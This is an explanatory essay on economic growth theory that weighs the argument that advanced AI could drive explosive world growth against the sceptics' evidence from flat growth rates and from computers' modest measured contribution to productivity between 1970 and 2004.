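# Slow growth and the productivity record of computers as objections to explosive AI-driven growth

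## Growth, productivity and the prediction of explosive growth

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and total world output now grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence could raise world growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. Sceptics answer that growth in the rich countries shows no sign of such a rise, and that sixty years of ever cheaper computers have barely raised measured productivity.

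### Output and productivity

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Final goods exclude the flour that a baker buys, because the price of the bread already includes it. Growth rates normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) reports that real US GDP was 2.9% higher in 2018 than in 2017, meaning that the country produced 2.9% more goods and services. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

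Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become large differences in the result.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The 10% row is roughly the fastest growth that any large economy has sustained. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, partly by adopting methods that richer countries already had. No large economy has sustained growth close to the rate in the last row.

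Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. In *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains its limits with three imaginary firms. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so he gets no more from his total inputs than Alice does. With the same number of workers and the same machine as Bob, Carlos digs a mile and a half. His advantage is in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain.

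Growth accounting applies this idea to whole economies. Robert Solow devised the method in 1957, and the version in BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook comes down to one line. Write g for a yearly growth rate, Y for output, K for capital (machines, buildings, software), L for labour, and a for the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital:

g(TFP) = g(Y) − a × g(K) − (1 − a) × g(L)

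Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of income. Capital contributes a third of 4%, or 1.33 points. Labour contributes two thirds of 1%, or 0.67 points. The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 2% (3% output less 1% hours). Half of that comes from TFP and half from the increase in capital per hour worked.

The income shares are the right weights only if markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and if doubling all inputs doubles output. With these weights, an input with a tiny share of income contributes little even when its quantity soars. TFP is the growth left over after the inputs are counted, so it includes new technology as well as better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers to better firms, and any error in measuring the other terms.

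TFP figures can also differ because authors use different conventions. The Stanford economist Charles Jones credits TFP with the extra investment that higher productivity brings about, which would turn the 1 point in the example into 1.5. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), he uses this convention and finds that output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. TFP, the part of growth that economists understand least, accounted for 2.0 points of that, and a better educated and more experienced workforce added about 0.3.

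### Two records that point different ways

US GDP per person rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, from about $3,000 to more than $50,000 in constant 2009 dollars. Jones shows that this growth was steady, averaging 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Growth was faster in some stretches of the second period, such as 1950 to 1973 (2.50%), and slower in others, such as 1973 to 1995 (1.82%), but none of these stretches lasted. The Great Depression cut income per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 it had already passed its earlier peak.

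This steadiness is odd, because those years brought many major inventions. In the journal version of Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones lists electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet, and observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. The blog's author, who is managing editor of the journal, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, steady growth is not evidence that technology matters little, but it does suggest that we should not expect one more important technology to change the growth rate by itself.

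The longer record looks quite different. Jones gives these average growth rates for western Europe and the United States together:

| Period | GDP per person, % a year | Population, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 |

Adding the two columns gives the approximate growth of total output, which rose from zero to about 2.7% a year. World figures show the same acceleration over a longer span. In the data that Davidson (2021) uses in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, growth of gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Davidson wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to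 know whether economics gave any reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI.

A curve fitted to the long historical series has output reaching infinity in 2047. Davidson does not trust that extrapolation because growth stopped accelerating around 1900, when rising incomes no longer brought larger families. The early data are also too poor to show whether growth sped up smoothly over millennia or jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution.

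The two records are compatible because one tracks income per person in the leading country, while the other tracks total world output, which also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up. The disagreement is over which trend to extend into the future. Davidson gives more weight to the steady 2% for the near future, because the recent data are good, and more to the long acceleration for forecasts many decades ahead. That seems fair, though the forecast still depends on what drove the acceleration and whether it could start again.

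### How easily one thing can replace another

The answer depends on how well machines can substitute for people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ.

Suppose a sandwich shop needs two tasks done, supplying bread and supplying cheese. If the recipe requires exactly two slices of bread for each slice of cheese, extra cheese is worthless without extra bread, and σ is 0. If customers would be just as happy eating cheese alone, the shop buys whichever is cheaper, and σ is infinite. Most cases lie in between. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define σ by how buyers respond to price changes. If cheese becomes 1% cheaper relative to bread, the shop uses σ% more cheese relative to bread.

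When σ is below 1, as cheese gets cheaper, the shop uses somewhat more of it but spends a smaller share of its budget on it, so bread makes up a growing share of the cost. Food as a whole has followed this pattern, since people spent a larger share of their incomes on it when it was scarce. When σ is above 1, cheese comes to take up most of the budget as it gets cheaper. Some papers instead use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

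Suppose σ is ½ and the shop initially spends equally on the two ingredients. Unlimited free cheese would at most double the number of sandwiches, because bread remains essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their account of slow growth on this property, which the section on bottlenecks sets out. If σ were above 1, enough cheese could replace the bread altogether.

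In an economy, capital corresponds to the cheese and labour to the bread. Estimates for today's economies generally put σ between capital and labour at 1 or below. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps producing good laptops and handing them out. Output rises at first because people work better with laptops, but investment alone cannot keep it rising once there is nobody left to use another one.

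### The argument for explosive growth

An input is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because a society can use some of its output to build machines. Human labour was too when more food meant more surviving children, but in rich countries it no longer is. The argument for explosive growth is that AI would make labour accumulable again.

Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any task a person can do, at lower cost. The labour force would then consist of people and robots, and society could add workers by building more robots. This would create two feedback loops of different strengths.

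The first needs no new inventions. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the review already mentioned, reduces it to one equation in its revised edition (2023), Y = AK + BL. Machines (K) and people (L) each produce output (Y) on their own, so machines don't sit idle when there are too few people to use them. A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1 and the economy reinvests 30% of its output, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year before wear and tear. Total output soon grows at nearly the same rate, because human work has become a small part of it.

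Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the cost of a digital worker to estimate whether A could be that high. The human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations a second, and current AI hardware that can match this costs about $15,000. At that price, in a simple model with no technological progress, growth passes 30% a year if the economy saves about a fifth of its income, which is an ordinary rate. The weak point is the assumption that software would need no more computation than the brain to do the same work. If a digital worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast.

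The second loop involves ideas, which are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a company that must buy a million computers to equip a million workers, while a spreadsheet program has to be written only once. Because existing ideas can be reused, doubling all the factories and workers is enough to double output. If some of the added workers do research and improve the technology as well, output more than doubles. The larger output supports a still larger workforce, and the growth rate itself rises.

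New ideas do get harder to find, and the models account for this. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by only about 25%. But doubling the factories and workers already doubles output, so with the TFP gain, twice the inputs yield about two and a half times the output. Growth in their model would keep accelerating even if doubling the factories and workers raised output by only 61% before the TFP gain.

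Natural resources would eventually limit growth, since investment can't create more land, but they earn less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if a fixed factor earns 5% of income and all other inputs can be accumulated, long-run output growth settles at twenty times the growth rate of total factor productivity. Productivity growth of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20% a year. Growth would be much slower if the fixed factor earned a larger share of income or if nothing could replace it.

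Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu add that output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, the product of a better than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time and a better than one-in-three chance that it causes explosive growth if it does. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

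More recent forecasts describe less extreme growth at an earlier date. In a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year, which is enough to double it in five years but only half of Davidson's threshold.

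The argument predicts explosive growth only if automation is complete or nearly so, and many critics accept that conditional claim. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects the acceleration to be slow because some tasks will take a long time to automate. Critics and proponents disagree mostly about how close to complete automation has to be, and how long the last tasks will take to automate.

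### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can raise output once, or it can raise the rate at which output keeps growing. Suppose an invention makes an economy 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread. Growth runs at about 3% instead of 2% for that decade and then returns to 2%, but output is permanently 10% higher than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect would be a lasting rise from 2% to 3%, which after a century would leave the economy more than two and a half times as large as it would otherwise have been.

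Davidson points out that in the standard task-based models, automating a fixed list of tasks raises the level of output once but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Keeping growth high requires either continually automating new tasks or automating all of them.

Level effects can raise growth for so long that the higher rate looks permanent. Americans had about 4 years of schooling on average in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and Jones attributes about half a percentage point of the 2% annual growth in income per person to this increase. Years of schooling cannot rise forever, and they have levelled off since the 1990s. He concludes that this and other one-time changes, including the rising share of people in research and the better matching of talent to jobs, supplied more than 80% of US growth since 1950. Steady growth over many decades may therefore come from a series of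 temporary boosts, some of which are running out.

A level effect can also be large enough to count as explosive growth while it lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that rapid automation could produce a surge in output even if growth later fell back. If automation made the world ten times richer over eight years, output would grow by 33% a year, which meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth. Spread over fifty years, the same tenfold gain comes to less than 5% a year.

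## The objection that growth should already be rising

A tenfold rise in growth seems unlikely to come without warning. Computers have been automating work for decades, and sceptics argue that if automation can multiply growth, some of the increase should be visible by now.

### The argument step by step

In its strongest form the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An economic transformation this large would build up over years, so growth would rise noticeably before it became explosive.
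2. Information technology has been automating work for decades, and AI continues the same process.
3. Over those decades growth has been flat or falling.
4. So either the transformation is not near, or automation does not raise growth in the way that the argument for explosive growth assumes.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, put nearly this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. If AI were going to transform the economy in 2030 or 2040, Wiblin asked, shouldn't growth be rising today, and have been rising for decades as information technology advanced? Instead it has been flat or declining for fifty years. Shulman replied that computers have so far been able to do only a small share of the economy's tasks.

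How much we can infer from flat growth depends on how quickly growth would accelerate. Suppose the growth rate doubled every five years from today's 3%. It would reach 30% after about seventeen years. On that assumption, flat growth in 2026 rules out explosive growth before the early 2040s. If the growth rate doubled every year instead, it would reach 30% in a little over three years, and flat growth today would rule out almost nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid automation over a brief period could produce a surge this fast. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for signs that should appear before national growth rises.

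Few people dispute the second premise's claim that computers have automated some work. They do dispute its claim that AI will have a larger effect of the same kind. People who expect explosive growth say that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is general and can even automate research. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, reply that the steam engine was general too. A nineteenth-century industrialist who saw coal turned into power for almost any purpose might also have expected limitless growth.

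The measured record supports the third premise. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) cites World Bank figures in which world productivity growth slowed from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s. But the lack of a rise in overall growth doesn't prove that computers contributed nothing. As with earlier inventions, the economy may have needed them just to keep growing at its usual rate. This weakens the objection only a little, since a technology that keeps growth steady is far from multiplying it by ten.

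The conclusion leaves two possibilities open. Someone who expects explosive growth in 2080 can accept the whole argument and choose the first, that the transformation is not near. To rule out explosive growth this century, a sceptic has to show that the mechanism itself is wrong. The main explanations of the computer record each reject a different step:

| Explanation | What it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
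| Too little automation | That computers have automated work on a scale that matters | Computers do only a small share of all tasks |
| Bottlenecks | That growth must rise gradually as automation spreads | Essential tasks that machines cannot do hold back output until few of them remain |
| Delay | That the gains from a new technology appear soon after it arrives | Firms take years to reorganise around it |
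| Mismeasurement | That growth has really been flat | Official statistics miss part of the gain |

Both sides use the bottleneck explanation, but they disagree about when, if ever, machines will do the last essential tasks. If the productivity record is weak mainly because of delay, growth should pick up as firms learn to use the technology they already have, whereas better use of existing computers will not help much if bottlenecks are the main cause.

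### Computers as a trial run for AI

Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written on AI and growth with Charles Jones, developed the argument from computing in a review of Davidson's report. He thinks AI could change the growth rate by automating the production of goods and services or by speeding up innovation, for example by doing the work of human researchers. Computers have already automated a widening range of production tasks, often very efficiently, and they are excellent research tools. Yet growth did not accelerate during the digital revolution, and US productivity growth seems if anything to have slowed.

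Computing itself has grown explosively. Jones estimates that calculations per unit of cost have risen by more than 30% a year, roughly the rate at which the whole world economy would have to grow to meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth. At 30% a year, a quantity grows about 500,000-fold in fifty years. Jones attributes the gap between growth in computing and growth in the economy to bottlenecks. Whatever becomes abundant also becomes cheap and shrinks as a share of GDP, as happened with corn, which machines now harvest in huge quantities.

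He doubts that even complete automation would be enough, because more machines do not always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars would not get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Large gains in transport would require much faster vehicles, which someone has to invent. Innovation has bottlenecks too, since theories need testing against new data. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to choose between two theories of physics, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

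The computer record is therefore good evidence against the claim that a very powerful general tool must raise growth even if it leaves many tasks to people. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do everything, because computers never came close to doing so. Jones accepts this distinction and says that AI might in theory change the growth rate if it could automate everything. His further doubts about cars and colliders rest on separate arguments that the history of computing neither supports nor refutes.

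Davidson replied that world output could rise enormously without new kinds of infrastructure. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. If AI let everyone live like them, output per person would rise a hundredfold, and if this took 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. Jones objected that this was a theory of poor countries catching up, and that many of them fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. Davidson agreed that governance matters, but said that skilled workers who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries, so a large supply of skilled digital labour might raise incomes there a good deal. This matters because the evidence for the objection comes mostly from the richest countries, while explosive growth is defined for the whole world.

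Ramani and Wang look further back and note that no invention, from the steam engine to the internet, pushed trend growth of GDP per person in the leading economy above 3% a year. They treat this record as a baseline that only strong evidence should change. In their view, AI may well matter as much as the steam engine or the internet did and still leave growth within its historical range.

This baseline comes from inventions that each left most work to people, so it is a good guide to the next such invention but a weaker guide to one that could do nearly all the work. Ramani and Wang concede that some growth models predict acceleration if AI automates innovation itself. They answer that this path is narrow, because the obstacles to automating the economy also stand in the way of automating AI research. Their essay, which The Gradient published in 2023, rested partly on technical limits, such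 as the cost of training larger models and a coming shortage of text to train them on. The growth record doesn't depend on those limits, so someone who is now far more impressed by AI than Ramani and Wang were can still accept their baseline.

### Curves that predict too much growth today

Another form of the objection, unrelated to computers, concerns the curves that researchers fit to ten thousand years of world output, such as the one that reaches infinity in 2047. These curves imply growth rates for the present as well as the future, and their implied rate for the present is wrong.

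The curve is a power law. Growth in any year t is inversely proportional to the number of years left before the date T at which output becomes infinite:

growth rate = c / (T − t)

A rough calculation shows the size of the error. In the data that Davidson uses, growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400, 647 years before 2047. That makes c about 0.003 × 647, or 1.94. In 2021, when he published his report, 26 years were left, so the curve implies growth of 1.94 ÷ 26, or a little over 7% a year, compared with the world's normal rate of about 3%. For 2026 it implies about 9%, so the error is getting larger.

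Davidson fixes this by anchoring the model to recent growth. The growth rate still rises as before, but it starts from the world's actual rate. In the simple formula above, this means choosing T so that growth in 2021 is 3%. The number of years left is then 1.94 ÷ 0.03, or about 65, so output becomes infinite around 2086, about 40 years later than in the original curve.

Re-anchoring the formula to current growth removes the contradiction with the data, but it also means that slow growth can never refute the model. If growth is still 3% in 2040, re-anchoring again puts the explosion at about 2105, and it stays 65 years away for as long as growth stays flat. Re-anchoring also doesn't explain why the original curve failed.

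The fall in family size is a better explanation. In the models that Davidson favours, growth accelerates only while more output leads to more workers and researchers. It should therefore have stopped accelerating when families shrank, which is about when it did. It could start accelerating again if AI did the work of additional workers and researchers. The date would then depend on progress in AI, so a curve fitted to ancient output couldn't predict it. The 7% misfit is a serious problem for forecasts that only extend the curve, but it doesn't refute the argument from automation.

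Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has some precedent. Benjamin Jones also objects that this ratio depends heavily on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The historical evidence is stronger for a rise of about three percentage points, and it includes nothing like the rise of nearly thirty points that another tenfold increase would mean.

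Davidson accepted part of this and said he would rely less on the ratio. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One notes that it has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other replies that it has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would squeeze centuries of progress into a decade. The second economist's argument sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong. Tamay Besiroglu makes a similar argument in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth. Farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, and industrial economies faster still, so accelerations of roughly this order are "something of a historical norm".

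These examples are a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth just because it sounds absurd. But they give little help in estimating how likely it is, since two or three accelerations are a very small sample and each had its own causes. By the end of the exchange, a decade of 30% growth seemed more plausible to Jones than a century of it, which would make people about 250 billion times richer. He finds that practically indistinguishable from infinity.

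### What economists forecast

Most economists who have answered surveys on long-run growth expect nothing close to explosive growth. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson could find in 2021, experts predicted on average that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year up to 2100. Every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5% a year.

Davidson gave three reasons for caution. The respondents did not specialise in such forecasts, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey showed them growth data for the twentieth century only, and did not mention the longer acceleration or advanced AI. It also never asked directly about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

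A newer survey addresses some of these concerns. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, nearly all of whom worked on AI or on growth and technological change. They also surveyed 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average. Respondents first forecast US growth taking into account everything they expected to happen, and then forecast it assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

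In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shorten years of research to months or days, and outperform all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI provides it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

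The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before each date:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Average growth over the previous five years was 2.4%, so the economists expected almost no change overall. Their median forecast for 2050 assuming rapid AI progress was still below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The typical range of uncertainty for that forecast was wide, from 1% to 7%. The AI experts were more optimistic, but their median was far below 10%.

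Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised annual total factor productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points. The economists expected growth in total factor productivity to rise by about half that much by 2030, and by about that much by 2050.

To explain why such capable technology would add so little to growth, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The survey is not independent evidence for the objection, because the economists drew a similar lesson from the same history as Ramani and Wang. Their forecasts do show that people who know that history well still found the lesson convincing when given a detailed description of powerful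 AI.

Two of Davidson's concerns remain in a weaker form. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but the argument for explosive growth depends on AI surpassing them at nearly all tasks. The survey also collected each person's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of GDP growth, but not their probability of growth above 30%. The analysis of the pooled forecasts capped growth at 10%, although some AI experts had predicted rates well above that.

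Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Their beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive mattered less. This is evidence against the common view that economists doubt explosive growth because they doubt AI will become highly capable.

Later polls in 2026 used vaguer questions. According to 冷眸, the *Financial Times* questioned 94 economists in October, and 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significant growth and productivity from AI within ten years. "Significant" could have meant half a percentage point or five. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a spring survey in which about 80% of economists, and about the same share of AI experts, thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much as it did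 in 2026.

Economists can be optimistic about AI and still doubt that it will cause explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas say that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. But they think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich after 15 years, which Moll and Imas regard as a massive change.

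Moll and Imas think double-digit growth needs five things at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it produces. Someone must be able to buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. Finally, AI has to automate research and set off explosive growth in technology. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Davidson's forecast runs to 2100.

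## What computers did to measured productivity from 1970 to 2019

Much of the sceptics' case rests on the decades when businesses adopted computers. The best-known description of those decades is one sentence from a book review.

### Solow's remark and the slowdown

"You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," Robert Solow wrote in *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), his *New York Times Book Review* review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable machines had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage. They said they didn't need to show a break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how effectively firms used the machines. Solow, who had devised growth accounting thirty years earlier, called this a cop-out. He thought that they, like everyone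 else, were embarrassed that what felt like a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, even in Japan.

The remark was an aside in a review mostly about how American manufacturers could compete with Japan and West Germany, and Solow gave no estimate of what computers had contributed. (Many websites wrongly credit the line to the *New York Review of Books*, which Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* corrects.) Economists now use "Solow paradox" for the pattern he noticed, in which heavy investment in computers coincided with weak productivity growth.

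The slowdown began around 1973. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* reports that US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973, but only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997. TFP growth fell from 2.2% a year to 0.3% over roughly the same periods.

Computing became far cheaper during the same years. The US figures in this table come from Oliner and Sichel's *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). The price is for a fixed amount of computing power, so it halves when a machine twice as powerful sells for the same amount.

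| Period | Price of computing power, % a year | Computing power in use, % a year | Computers' share of business equipment and buildings at the end, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–75 | −18.6 | 24.5 | 0.6% |
| 1975–80 | −15.0 | 34.8 | 0.9% |
| 1980–85 | −14.7 | 36.7 | 1.8% |
| 1985–90 | −11.0 | 19.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990–93 | −18.3 | 18.3 | 2.0% |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so they are somewhat smaller than ordinary percentages for increases and somewhat larger for decreases. Their sum implies that computing power costing $100 in 1970 cost about $3 in 1993.

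Computers may still have raised growth while something else lowered it by more. Economists lacked a good explanation for the slowdown even in 2000, when Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel conceded that growth accounting could only attribute most of it to an unexplained fall in TFP growth. They and others therefore had to estimate computers' contribution to growth directly.

### How growth accounting measures computers

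Computers can raise measured productivity in two ways. Businesses that use them get more output from each worker, and businesses that make them learn to make more computing power from the same inputs.

Growth accounting treats the computers that businesses use as one more kind of capital:

contribution of using computers = computers' share of income × growth of the computer stock

To explain labour productivity instead of total output, economists use the growth of the computer stock per hour worked.

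Computers' share of income is hard to measure because no firm's accounts show what its computers earn. Oliner and Sichel assumed that businesses keep buying computers until the last dollar spent on them earns the same net return as a dollar spent on any other equipment. They estimated this return at 12.3% a year for 1970 to 1992. A computer also lost about 24.3% of its value each year, mainly because better ones came out. It therefore had to earn 36.6 cents a year for each dollar of its value to be worth buying, compared with 15.4 cents for other equipment and buildings. Computers' share of income is then 36.6% of the value of all business computers, divided by total business income.

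The second contribution comes from the industry that makes computers:

contribution of making computers = the industry's output as a share of total output × its TFP growth

A follow-up, *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000), inferred TFP growth in computer and chip making from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while the prices of labour and materials stay the same, chipmakers must use fewer inputs per chip to avoid bankruptcy, so the fall in price reflects a rise in productivity. Weak demand can also lower prices, but the profit margin of Intel, the largest chipmaker, rose from 20% of sales in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, which suggests that costs had fallen.

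Like Bob's excavator in the trench-digging example, a bank's computers raise its labour productivity but not its TFP if they produce just enough to justify their cost. The bank's TFP rises only if computers bring some further benefit, such as a better way of working that spreads from one bank to another. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and we would expect to find them if computers were transforming the rest of the economy.

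### Too few computers to matter much

Oliner and Sichel estimated that from 1970 to 1992, computers generated 0.6% of business income and the stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.17 percentage points to annual growth, and their more exact year-by-year calculation gives 0.16. Business output grew by 2.77% a year, so computers accounted for about 6% of that growth. All other capital contributed 1 percentage point a year.

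The stock of computing power grew 27.6% a year, or more than 400-fold in 22 years. It contributed so little because its share of income was small and stayed small, as computing became cheaper almost as fast as businesses bought more of it. (The section on bottlenecks explains why.) Oliner and Sichel replied to Solow that computers were not everywhere, judging by their share of income. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) lists this point first among explanations for the paradox.

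Computers made up 7.6% of business investment in equipment and buildings in 1993, measured at that year's prices. Some statistics from the time put the share at 17.8% because they valued computers at 1987 prices. Computers were far more expensive in 1987, so the higher figure overstates what businesses were spending on them.

The estimate of 0.16 points depends on the assumption that computers earn the same net return as other capital. Oliner and Sichel tried replacing that assumption with the most favourable evidence they could find. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found that, in 367 large firms, computers earned 81 cents a year for each dollar invested, more than twice the standard estimate. If that were true of all businesses, computers would have contributed 0.35 points a year from 1987 to 1991. Alan Krueger had found that people who used computers at work earned up to 15% more than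 similar people who did not. The share of workers using them rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If the whole pay difference reflected what computers added, the increase in their use would have raised output by 15% of 12.8%, or 1.92%, over five years, which is 0.38 points a year.

Oliner and Sichel also considered whether official statistics missed a dollar of output from computers for every dollar they recorded, which would double the contribution to 0.32 points. Adding software and the staff who ran the systems brought it to about 0.4 points for 1987–93. These figures are small compared with the slowdown of the early 1970s, which took about 1.5 points off productivity growth.

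There are also reasons to think 0.16 is too high. Without computers, businesses would have bought more of other equipment, which would also have produced something. Businesses also had to spend much of what computers earned on replacing them. After subtracting that cost, Oliner and Sichel put the contribution to growth at only 0.06 points a year.

So the weak productivity statistics in 1987 were poor evidence about how useful computers were. Firms could have been earning excellent returns on their computers with little effect on the national figures. The estimates are also evidence against the view that computers were transforming the economy in the 1980s and the statistics missed it, because even generous assumptions add only a few tenths of a point.

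In 1994, a year before output growth began to pick up, Oliner and Sichel predicted that rapid growth in purchases of hardware and software would probably not, by itself, increase it much.

### The revival of 1995 to 2004

US labour productivity growth roughly doubled after 1995 and stayed high for nine years. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) gives the fullest breakdown. Information technology (IT) here means computer hardware, software and communications equipment, and making IT includes making chips. The first row of the table shows the growth rate of output per hour in US business outside farming, and the other rows show each source's contribution in percentage points.

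| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth, % a year | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| *Total from IT* | *0.77* | *1.50* | *0.64* |
| TFP growth in all other business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital, workers' skills and adjustments | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The contribution in the first column is much larger than the 0.16 points in the 1994 study, mainly because it also includes software, communications equipment and the making of IT. The use of computer hardware alone contributed 0.18 points in 1974–95, close to the earlier estimate.

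Economists began to explain the revival while it was still going on. In *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Kevin Stiroh of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed to computer prices, which they found had fallen by 15% a year in 1990–95 and by 28% a year in 1995–98. Businesses responded by buying far more computers, and according to Oliner and Sichel, their spending on computers, adjusted for power, more than quadrupled in about four years.

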